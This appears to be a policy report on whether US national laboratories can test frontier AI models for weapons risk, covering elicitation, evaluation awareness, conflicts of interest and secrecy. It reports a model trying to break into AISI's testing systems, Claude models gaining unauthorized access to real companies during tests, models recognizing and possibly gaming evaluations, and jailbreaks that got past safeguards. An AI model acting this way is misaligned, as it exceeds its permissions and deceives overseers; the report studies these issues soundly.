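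For nuclear weapons, the answer depends largely on the law, which allows only people with clearances to grade answers against Restricted Data. In biology and chemistry, the laboratories compete with many other organizations that employ good graders.

Graders also have to find out how an agent got its answer, because a weapons scientist who marked only the final answers would miss cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a model a hacking task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI built an automated monitor to detect cheating and had to revise it several times to reduce false alarms. It still treats the monitor's count of cheating cases as a minimum.

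### How much elicitation changes a result

*EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Argonne evaluates AI models as research assistants and provides the clearest numbers from a national laboratory. In one experiment, the researchers tested whether models could rediscover the main idea of a prize-winning 2024 computer science paper about saving copies of a model during training without slowing the training down.

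GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key insight. OpenAI's o1-preview needed one when researchers used it through Argonne's interface, which adds instructions suited to science. Someone who stopped after giving GPT-4o one prompt would have concluded that it could not do the task. But both the model and the instructions differed, so the comparison does not show how much the instructions helped.

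Search tools made an even bigger difference. Perplexity Pro, which searches the web, got an A for working out the solution, while Claude 3 and Llama 3 405B got a D or E. But Perplexity had found the paper itself. A weapons evaluation that allowed this would realistically test what a user could obtain, though it would poorly measure whether the model could work out something unpublished.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, explains that software that lets a model plan and use tools can raise the model's biological capability. The resulting agent may also give help that the model alone would refuse.

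Results of safeguard tests depend heavily on how long skilled testers keep trying. AISI's red teamers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still get past, to some extent, the safeguards of every system they tested. A team that stopped after an hour would probably have broken the older model and reported that the newer one was secure.

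None of these comparisons isolates the skill of the tester. A better experiment would give a weapons scientist, a laboratory machine-learning researcher and a developer-trained evaluator the same model, the same tasks and the same number of hours. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. It would be cheap to run on harmless tasks and would provide direct evidence on whether the laboratories need outside help.

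### Building tools for agents

Laboratory machine-learning researchers look more competitive at the kind of programming that an agent evaluation needs. Livermore's Stormbreaker testbed and Argonne's ChemGraph system for chemistry simulations both required it.

The laboratories may also be better than AI companies at keeping a test isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic missed one of the incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no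 others of similar severity.

For decades, national laboratories have run computers that are cut off from the internet. An agent on a classified network could still misbehave, but the same configuration error would be much less likely to let it reach a stranger's server. The drawback is that an isolated agent cannot use the live web, which a real attacker could use.

### Models that recognize a test

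A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests a model's behavior rather than its knowledge.

Anthropic used a narrower measure, in which investigators read the model's internal activity with specialized tools and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The figures come from the company's system card, as discussed by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate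 of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

The complaint is fair because a model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave normally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a third figure, for the earlier Mythos Preview, which privately considered that it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy. The three figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend.

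Very high awareness makes the effect hard to measure. Suppose evaluators run 500 conversations and the model considers the possibility of a test in 96 percent of them. Only 20 conversations remain for comparison. If the model behaves well in all 20, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate of bad behavior is still about 14 percent:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A model might also recognize a test without mentioning it, so even those 20 conversations may not provide a reliable comparison. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects this recognition to become harder to detect as models get better at hiding it.

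Evaluators can make the test look more like ordinary use. AISI built a tool for this on top of Petri, an open-source program for alignment evaluations. Evaluators can also examine the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did, but that requires access to the weights and people who know how to interpret the activity.

Developers and specialist institutes have published most of the work on this problem, and no national laboratory appears to have published a comparable study of a frontier model. Weapons scientists could still help by making tests more realistic. An exam question about plutonium looks like a test because hardly anyone asks one in everyday life, but a cleared engineer could write messages that resemble those from a real project, with missing data and irrelevant complaints about a supplier.

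### Statistics and uplift

The laboratories' long experience with uncertainty should help them test AI models, and some of their AI work reflects it. Cappello and colleagues developed question rephrasing, a method that tests whether a model gives the same answer when only the wording changes. When they wrote the same molecules in different standard notations, GPT-4's accuracy fell on most of the chemistry datasets. A weapons evaluation that asked each question in only one way could miss this weakness.

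They also asked a model the same questions repeatedly and used the spread of its answers to predict which were wrong. These predictions scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Practice has been less consistent. Romero-Severson and colleagues advised against aiming for statistical significance, but their advice on choosing a task was much better. They recommend a task that is safe, resembles what an attacker would do, splits into stages that people can attempt separately, and has results that do not depend on an observer's opinion. It should also be hard enough that almost nobody in the comparison group finishes. If it is too easy, they suggest adding obstacles, such as a time limit or mislabeled samples.

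*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial, conducted outside the national laboratories, that came closer to this ideal. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use language models or only the internet for tasks that together modeled a sequence of virology techniques. The researchers published their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group. In the group with models, 5.2 percent of people completed the sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

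These percentages are consistent with 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. Those counts give a 95 percent interval of roughly −9 to +6 percentage points for the difference, so a large benefit from the models of mid-2025 is unlikely, at least for finishing the whole sequence. The Los Alamos pilot was far too small to rule one out. The larger trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but it shows that a team does not need a national laboratory to measure uplift in laboratory work.

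Deciding what a result means for a real threat is harder, and doing it properly takes both a weapons scientist and someone who knows models. The scientist has to judge whether the harmless task resembles the dangerous one, and the model expert has to judge whether the participants used their model well, since novices who prompt badly could make a helpful model look useless.

### The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam

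The laboratories' biggest public exercise with frontier models was the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session on February 28, 2025. Staff at nine laboratories spent the day trying OpenAI's models on their own research problems, and several laboratories also used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* put attendance at about 1,500, while *It's Time to Jam*, Brookhaven's account by Plata and Yazak, put it at more than 1,600.

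Each scientist brought a hard problem and recorded the prompts, the answers and an assessment. Oak Ridge National Laboratory described the aim as gaining experience with the models and preparing to develop benchmark problems in science. OpenAI counted more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts. That is about 13 prompts per scientist and five per question, so most attempts were fairly brief.

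The scientists' comments show both their strengths and the limits of their experience. Paul Baity, a Brookhaven physicist, deliberately chose a difficult problem with a checkable answer, as a good task writer does. Baity spotted an early error the model made about a particle's spin. But the model could not work out which files its new code affected, and Baity needed most of the day to get a working program. Baity thought that for moderately complex work, prompting the model probably took as long as writing the code.

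Kuan-Chieh Hsu, also at Brookhaven, did not solve the chosen problem and wanted to try again with a different prompting strategy. This result does not show whether the model lacked the ability or a more practiced user would have succeeded. OpenAI staff were in the room to help. Their presence was useful for learning, but it also suggests that the scientists were not expected to manage alone.

The jam was not a safety test, and its organizers did not present it as one. Nobody specified an attacker or tried to get the models to give harmful help. Scientists chose their own problems, so the models had no common set of tasks on which to be compared. The jam also had no group working without AI.

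The jam session's rules would also be unsuitable for a safety test. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), participants and laboratory leaders first reviewed the records for sensitive material. Each developer then reviewed the sessions that used its models and flagged items for removal. Developers could train their models on the approved records, which would spoil the questions for later tests. Publications could not link results to a particular model unless all participating developers agreed.

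These terms make sense for joint research. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the jam as a source of feedback for developing future systems. The jam probably helped evaluation mainly by training scientists, since it gave more than a thousand of them a day's practice with models that many had not used before.

### Argonne's methods

Argonne has gone much further than a one-day event. Cappello and colleagues combine four kinds of evaluation:

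- multiple-choice questions, which quickly test a wide range of knowledge;
- open-ended problems, such as writing scientific code;
- "lab-style" experiments, in which an expert works through a research problem with several models and grades each step;
- "field-style" experiments, which analyze how many scientists use a model in their own work.

The lab-style experiments most resemble an expert weapons evaluation. The first three involved about 100 prompts and 20 hours of conversation, and produced about 250 pages of material. The experts had never used AI models as research assistants. The method gives rich detail, but two researchers needed five or six hours to analyze and compare models on one task, so it would be hard to repeat for every new release.

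Argonne used the field-style method at its own smaller jam in November 2024, where it recorded 180 conversations with o1-preview. About half of the researchers compared the model to a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher, but only 21 percent thought it offered notably novel solutions. These ratings came from volunteers and measured their impressions of the model, not whether its answers were correct.

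The team then had another model, Llama 3.3, score 125 of the conversations on 29 scientific skills. Llama 3.3 listed experimental design and critical evaluation of evidence among o1-preview's weaknesses. Cappello and colleagues called this a proof of concept that needed human checking, because AI graders tend to be too generous. They were right to be cautious, since they had not yet validated their automated grader.

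Argonne and Livermore also collaborated on CHEMRISK, a benchmark for risky chemical knowledge. It uses properties such as a crystal's density as stand-ins for knowledge about explosives. On molecular design, GPT-4o scored 40 percent and o1 scored 100 percent. All the published scores are multiples of 20 percent, so each category may have had as few as five questions. In that case, o1 correctly answered three questions that GPT-4o got wrong. If the models were equally good, there would be a one-in-eight chance of all three disagreements favoring o1, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

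The method was at an early stage in February 2025, and Argonne planned to work with NIST and other laboratories on similar safety tests. The method is good evidence that laboratory researchers can design evaluations, but not that they can find everything a frontier model can do, which was not its purpose.

### Other laboratory research

Other laboratories have published work on testing AI, though most of it concerns scientific usefulness or the security of AI systems. Brookhaven's Center for Functional Nanomaterials released SciAidanBench, with public code and data, alongside *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026). Oak Ridge opened its Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research in 2023 to study how attackers could exploit AI systems, which is closer to testing models for vulnerabilities than to testing whether they could help an attacker. The center's early subjects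 included cybersecurity, biometric recognition, and nuclear nonproliferation.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has taken part in government testing through the TRAINS taskforce. Its two representatives are Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI, and Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, according to the laboratory's *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024). Including a psychologist is sensible because uplift trials test people as much as models.

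Baweja also co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025), a report on what 15 experts from four other laboratories thought NNSA's Office of International Nuclear Security should do about AI. The office helps other countries protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage, so the experts' priorities were AI for security cameras, computer networks and the detection of disloyal employees. The title could easily mislead, because these priorities did not include whether a chatbot could help design a weapon.

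The experts proposed a testbed where the office could evaluate such systems in a standard way. One of them had already tested commercial video software against simulated break-ins, which requires the same attention to missed detections and false alarms as testing a misuse classifier. But the experts disagreed about language models, and one saw "no clear use case" for them yet. The group also thought that institutions with more resources or deeper AI expertise should lead fundamental AI research. This advice concerned one office's role, so it doesn't show that all laboratory researchers lack that expertise.

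### Pay, clearances and retention

The laboratories would have to recruit or train people whom AI developers also want. The contractors that run most of the laboratories cannot offer shares in a fast-growing company. There appear to be no public figures on how many AI researchers leave the laboratories for AI developers each year, or how much more they earn afterward.

NNSA does not have a reliable estimate of its wider scientific workforce needs either. GAO reported in July 2026 that NNSA had asked the contractors at its sites how much more money they would need for scientific and engineering staff over 20 years. Their answers totaled $1.2 billion a year, more than NNSA had expected to spend on additional staff, equipment and facilities combined. Officials did not trust the figure, partly because the laboratories had interpreted the question differently, and they had no plans to complete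 the analysis. NNSA has since outlined steps to complete it, in response to GAO's recommendation.

The estimate covers weapons science in general, so it does not show how many AI evaluators the laboratories lack. Forty evaluators at an assumed $1 million each, including overhead, would cost $40 million a year, or about 3 percent of the contractors' estimate. NNSA could afford this if it considered the work important. It might find it harder to explain to senior warhead designers why new evaluators earn several times as much as they do.

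Clearances add delay. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and the one for GPT-6 Astra in September. If a Q clearance took nine months, a recruit who applied in March would still have been waiting when GPT-6 Astra came out. The recruit could practice on unclassified tasks while waiting. A Q clearance also normally requires US citizenship, which rules out many of the people who work on frontier models.

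Job security used to be one of the government's advantages as an employer, but recent cuts have weakened it. In February 2025 DOE dismissed NNSA employees, hundreds of them according to press reports, and withdrew most of the dismissals within days. The employees were federal staff, not laboratory scientists, but the dismissals would not have reassured anyone considering leaving a company for nuclear security work.

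Training existing staff avoids the wait for a clearance, because weapons scientists already have one. But AI developers may try to hire away a warhead designer who becomes excellent at testing frontier models. The laboratories would also have to give these scientists newer models to practice on than the o3 installed on Venado.

### Substitute, complement or poor fit?

One argument that the laboratories could replace developer-trained evaluators is that elicitation techniques go out of date quickly. Everyone has to relearn part of the job with each generation of models, so a capable scientist might catch up within a year or two. AISI started in 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A laboratory with thousands of scientists should be able to do the same.

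But AISI had help from the industry from the start. It recruited senior researchers from AI developers, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also tested some models before release. Its example shows that a government can build a strong team in a few years, but not that it can do so without anyone trained at an AI developer. Replacing those evaluators with laboratory scientists therefore looks more realistic as a long-term goal than as a plan for the next set of models.

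The case for combining the two groups is stronger than the case for replacing one with the other. Developers already do this. In Anthropic's crop-protection exercise, each biologist worked with an expert in using language models. In Britain, AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defense science agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In an American version, evaluators trained at AI companies could work out the best prompts and tools on harmless engineering problems. Weapons scientists would then use those methods to ask the real questions on a classified system.

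This division could fail if methods that worked on the harmless problems did not work on the real ones. The outside evaluators could not fix the methods because they would not be allowed to see what went wrong. The team would therefore need at least a few people with both a clearance and long experience with frontier models. NNSA's red teaming of Claude may have produced some such people.

A more skeptical view is that the laboratories should stick to weapons topics. Knowledge of plutonium or pathogens does not help determine whether a model is deceiving its developer, and the laboratories have published little about such deception. S. 2938 would nevertheless put DOE in charge of testing for scheming and loss of control. AISI and the developers started this work several years earlier, and their experience is more valuable because evaluators need to notice when a model has detected that it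 is being tested.

This argument is convincing for tests of a model's own intentions, but limiting the laboratories to "weapons topics" is too narrow. Livermore's power-grid tests draw on engineering knowledge that few AI specialists have. Isolated computers would also be useful for testing an agent that might try to escape, whoever designed the test. For tests of deception, DOE would do better to provide the computers and let experienced outside evaluators lead, at least until a laboratory team has matched their results on the same model.

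## How independent and accountable is testing by the laboratories?

The laboratories get little of their money from AI developers, but they rely on developers for access to models, which is enough to create a conflict of interest. Accountability is the more serious problem, because outsiders cannot check what NNSA finds, and in June 2026 Trump ended the yearly assessment that DOE had to send the president. There is no public evidence that a laboratory has softened a finding to please a company, but the findings are secret, so the public might not know if one had.

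### What the companies provide

On December 18, 2025, DOE and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on AI for science, including work on the Genesis Mission. The memorandum lets them share information. Specific projects, perhaps in fusion energy, would need later agreements. OpenAI did not mention any payment in its announcement.

DOE announced 24 such agreements that day. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) also lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, along with chipmakers and cloud companies. Of the five developers that have probably trained models large enough for S. 2938 to cover, only Meta is missing. DOE therefore partners with nearly every company whose models NNSA would most want to test.

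All 17 laboratories belong to the Genesis Mission's consortium, whose members had promised more than $800 million in support by July 2026. This included computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and direct funding (U.S. Department of Energy [DOE], 2026). DOE did not break the total down by company, so the developers' share is unknown.

Even the full amount would not make the laboratories financially dependent. If it all arrived in one year and DOE divided it equally, each laboratory would get about $47 million. That is about 1 percent of what Sandia spent on research and development in fiscal 2025, and 2 percent of what Livermore spent.

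The laboratories' use of the models creates a stronger tie. Scientists at the three weapons laboratories use OpenAI's o3 on Venado, and Livermore had made Claude available to its whole staff before Trump's ban. Once scientists have built their work around a donated or discounted model, the disruption from losing it would far outweigh its price. A laboratory that gave such a model a poor evaluation would be criticizing a product its staff use, from a company that its sponsor calls a partner.

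The pressure a company could apply depends on where the model runs. OpenAI cannot remotely switch off a copy on a classified government computer, although it can decline to supply the next version. A company that provides access through its own servers can withdraw that access in minutes.

Companies can also influence what a laboratory publishes. Under the AI Jam's rules, published results could name a model only if its developer agreed. In a safety test, the same rule would let developers veto the most important finding.

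### Either side can end the testing

No federal law requires a developer to let NNSA test a model. A developer can refuse, delay testing, or provide only the version with safeguards, and it has the most reason to do so when it expects a bad result.

Developers can distort the government's overall picture by holding back dangerous models, even if the laboratories conduct every test honestly. Suppose developers build 20 models in a year and four are dangerous. If they hold back two of the dangerous ones, the laboratories will find two dangerous models among 18 and report a rate of 11 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent.

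The government can end the relationship too, for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, parts of the NSA, the lead agency for classified cyber testing, lost access to Claude Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

Courts have disagreed about the government's treatment of Anthropic. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. In a separate case about a different rule, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 on September 25 to let the Pentagon keep its "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work.

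A tester therefore needs more than independence from the companies. If NNSA had declared Claude dangerous that summer, Anthropic's supporters might have suspected retaliation, and if it had cleared an OpenAI model, critics might have suspected favoritism toward a partner. Publishing the evidence would be the obvious way to answer either suspicion, but NNSA could publish very little of it.

### What the conflict-of-interest rules cover

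Sixteen of the laboratories are federally funded research and development centers. *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, part of the government's general contracting rules, requires such centers to avoid organizational conflicts of interest. The rules have long used that term for situations in which a contractor's other activities or relationships might impair its objectivity, whether or not they actually do. By that standard, a laboratory that both tests a developer's models and does research with the developer has at least a potential conflict.

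DOE puts the same duty into its laboratory contracts, but the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *970.5235-1 Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* also allows outside work. Unless the contract rules it out, the contractor may accept work from a "nonsponsor", meaning any other organization that pays for a specific project. A DOE contracting officer has to add the work to the contract. The clause also requires the contractor to disclose its affairs fully to DOE, but not to the public.

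There are three gaps in how these rules apply to AI testing:

- They bind the contractor, not DOE. A laboratory could follow them perfectly while its sponsor was promoting a partnership with the company under test.
- A company that lends a model without paying for a project may not count as a nonsponsor. DOE has other agreements for joint research, but the clause on outside work was not written with free access to a product in mind.
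- The federal criminal law on financial conflicts covers civil servants, and most laboratory staff are not civil servants. The contractor's own policies have to deal with a tester who owns shares in a developer or is hoping for a job there.

A laboratory could reduce the conflict by separating its testers from its research partnerships. The testers would have their own budget and managers, and could report results without the company's approval. No laboratory appears to have published such a plan for AI.

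### The case for research centers as outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists sees the same legal category as a source of independence. Its proposal in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concerns the cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. The director of the NSA helps set the secret standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch a mistake.

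It proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centers as third-party assessors. The four candidates it names are MITRE's national security center, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check the security of cloud services for federal use.

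The argument for choosing these centers is that their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers they would assess and therefore have no stake in whether a particular model gets the label. The Federation accepts that another layer of review would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

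The first step is weaker than it sounds, even for the Defense Department's centers. *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* requires each agreement to state whether a center may take outside work and from whom, and the possible customers include for-profit companies, so how strict the restriction is depends on the agreement. The Defense Department's supplement to the general rules, DFARS, adds one protection. Under its *235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, the department cannot fund a center whose board members also sit on the board of a company with a defense contract, unless it has approved a conflict-of-interest policy for them.

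The argument applies only partly to DOE's laboratories. The government provides their core funding, so a bad report on a model would not threaten their survival. But a laboratory can have a stake in a developer's goodwill even without receiving its money. The laboratories use developers' models every day, belong to a consortium that accepts developers' support, and sometimes study models with a developer's help, as Los Alamos did in the biology trial that it paid for itself.

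The Federation also pays less attention to independence from the sponsor. A center that depends on Defense Department contracts would be checking the NSA, which is part of that department. The department is also a large customer of the developers. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each, according to Salem. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation's proposal for a new research center for the Commerce Department, praises such centers both for objective analysis and for alignment with government priorities. These conflict when the priority is to promote American AI.

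It would make more sense for each department's centers to check the other department's tests. Livermore or Sandia could review the NSA's cyber benchmark, since neither reports to the Defense Department. One of the Defense Department's centers could review NNSA's nuclear tests, if its reviewers had access to Restricted Data. The ties to developers would remain, but the reviewer would not have to criticize its own sponsor.

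### The security risk of close partnerships

Working closely with developers also gives spies more places to attack. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that classified nuclear weapons systems are on closed networks, but much of the research around them is not. Training data, scientific models and shared cloud tools are often in less protected places. If a company's systems are there too, an intruder looking for commercial secrets might also find information related to nuclear weapons.

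CSIS also worries that after such a break-in, the government could mistake a thief who only wanted an unreleased model for one scouting nuclear systems, and retaliate much more strongly than it would for ordinary theft. The risk of such retaliation might deter some attackers, but it would make a misunderstanding more dangerous.

As more companies and universities share a laboratory's data, attackers may be able to get it through the partner with the weakest security. CSIS gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts. CSIS recommends strict identity checks for anyone joining the planned American Science Cloud, a system for sharing scientific data. It also recommends keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

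These are good reasons for caution about joint research, but they apply less to testing. In a weapons evaluation, the company's model can go onto an isolated government computer and never come out, and the company can receive a short written summary. A joint research program needs data to move back and forth for years. Testing still creates another copy of a valuable model that someone could steal, so a developer can reasonably ask how the laboratory will protect or destroy it.

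CSIS also sees benefits in the partnerships, including AI systems that could find problems in the nuclear stockpile or detect intruders. But the security argument is another reason to keep testing separate from the partnerships, because a test that needs only a one-way transfer should not depend on a company's permanent connection to a laboratory.

### Secret tests and secret results

Most recent criticism of secret AI testing has been about the NSA. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives the GAO no role. Researchers and smaller companies cannot find out what the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where regulators publish their criteria and courts can eventually examine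 the records.

Control over NNSA's nuclear testing is at least as concentrated, since NNSA chooses the questions, runs the test, marks the answers and decides what the result means. The yearly assessment that Trump ended would not have changed this, because DOE was judging its own methods.

Secrecy can hide mistakes that make a model look safer than it is or that lead officials to press a company to restrict a harmless one. In open science, another team could repeat the test. When the laboratories test a model, its developer receives only general findings and has little basis for an appeal.

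Legal efforts to get information about the cyber tests have had limited success. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September 2026 the government released 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that the framework had been "very partly" revealed. The White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A similar lawsuit would probably reveal even less about nuclear tests, because the Act exempts classified information and Restricted Data.

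Unclassified testing has also become less open. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The White House's closer control of CAISI has also raised concerns about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Commerce therefore does not currently offer an example of openness for DOE to follow, though its partner Scale AI published the DualChem results in October.

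### What could DOE publish safely?

The main argument for keeping tests secret is that publishing them would help attackers. Hickok acknowledges that a secret cyber benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. The argument is even stronger for nuclear weapons, because a good question can reveal which step experts consider difficult, and an attacker can learn from a detailed score which model to ask about it.

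None of this justifies hiding how evaluators ran the test. The table separates details that would help an attacker from those that would mainly help a reader judge the quality of the test.

| Detail | Could DOE publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | No | They may contain or reveal Restricted Data |
| Scores on particular technical steps | Usually not | They could guide an attacker to the most useful model |
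| Model version, safeguards, tools and number of attempts | Usually | They show how thorough the elicitation was |
| Type of attacker and comparison group | In general terms | They show what "uplift" means in the test |
| How often independent graders agreed | Yes | It shows how reliable the marking was |
| Company agreements and testers' financial interests | Yes, without names | They are not weapons information |
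| Overall risk rating | Usually, sometimes after a delay | Google has published one from unnamed outside evaluators |

Other evaluators already combine private questions with public methods. Scale AI keeps its DualChem questions private, and NIST's AI Technology Evaluation grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NNSA also showed that it can separate its questions from its methods when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs without an answer key.

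A finding that a model is dangerous is harder to publish than a finding that it is safe. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, DOE could wait to publish until the developer had fixed the problem, as security researchers often do with software flaws. But waiting would not help if the model's weights were already public, and announcing that the model gives excellent weapons advice might then help attackers more than it helps the public.

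### Who could check the secret part?

Even when the method is published, the public has to take NNSA's word for the questions and scores. People who have security clearances but don't work for the testing program would have to check them.

**Cleared review panels** could check the testing most thoroughly. Suppose evaluators collected 2,000 answers and a panel re-marked a random 100 without seeing the original marks. At 15 minutes per answer, this would take 25 hours. If the panel disagreed with ten marks, the 95 percent interval for the disagreement rate would be about 5 to 18 percent, and DOE could publish that figure without revealing anything about weapons. The panel should also include someone with long experience of frontier models, who could judge whether the evaluators had tried hard enough to elicit the model's abilities.

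The weapons laboratories already use this kind of review for warheads. Each has a team of experts that challenges its yearly assessment of the stockpile, and Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's work. Extending the practice to AI would be a fairly small change.

Keeping a panel independent may be the harder problem. The Trump administration has dismissed hundreds of outside experts who advised the government on science, according to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026). A panel that Congress created by law, with fixed terms for its members, would be harder to dismiss. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested a reserve, for emergencies, of experts who already have security clearances. A review panel could draw on the same people. The institute also wants qualified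 outside evaluators to have access to models, partly because government testers may be unable to keep up with new releases.

**Inspectors general and GAO** are better suited to checking the process. DOE's inspector general can examine secret records and could find out whether tests took place on time, whether testers disclosed their financial interests, and whether a company got to edit a report. Auditors would need outside help to judge a question about plutonium. The inspector general's office is also exposed to political pressure. Trump dismissed DOE's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025.

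GAO works for Congress, so the president cannot direct its audits. It already audits NNSA, and a committee could ask it to examine the AI testing without a new law. It has also begun testing AI products itself. In November 2026 it reported that its investigators had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for attacks despite the products' safeguards, according to Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*. GAO tested the safeguards on public products, not secret nuclear knowledge, but the tests show that a federal watchdog can name the companies and publish an unfavorable result.

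**Congressional committees** can hear secret results in closed sessions and control DOE's budget. At a briefing in spring 2026, members of Congress saw a demonstration of how people could use AI tools to plan terrorist attacks, according to an article posted by the House Homeland Security Committee. But the agency or company that gives a demonstration chooses what to show. To check a testing program, a committee would need staff with security clearances who could read the full reports and call in the evaluators.

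Committees also need to use their powers, because a request alone may not be enough. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing as much of its research as possible. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that openness helps American researchers and cited the center's published findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. More than four months later, the center was still not publishing, according to ABC News. Congress could instead make part of DOE's funding for AI testing depend on a yearly report, with a classified version for the committees and a public summary of the methods.
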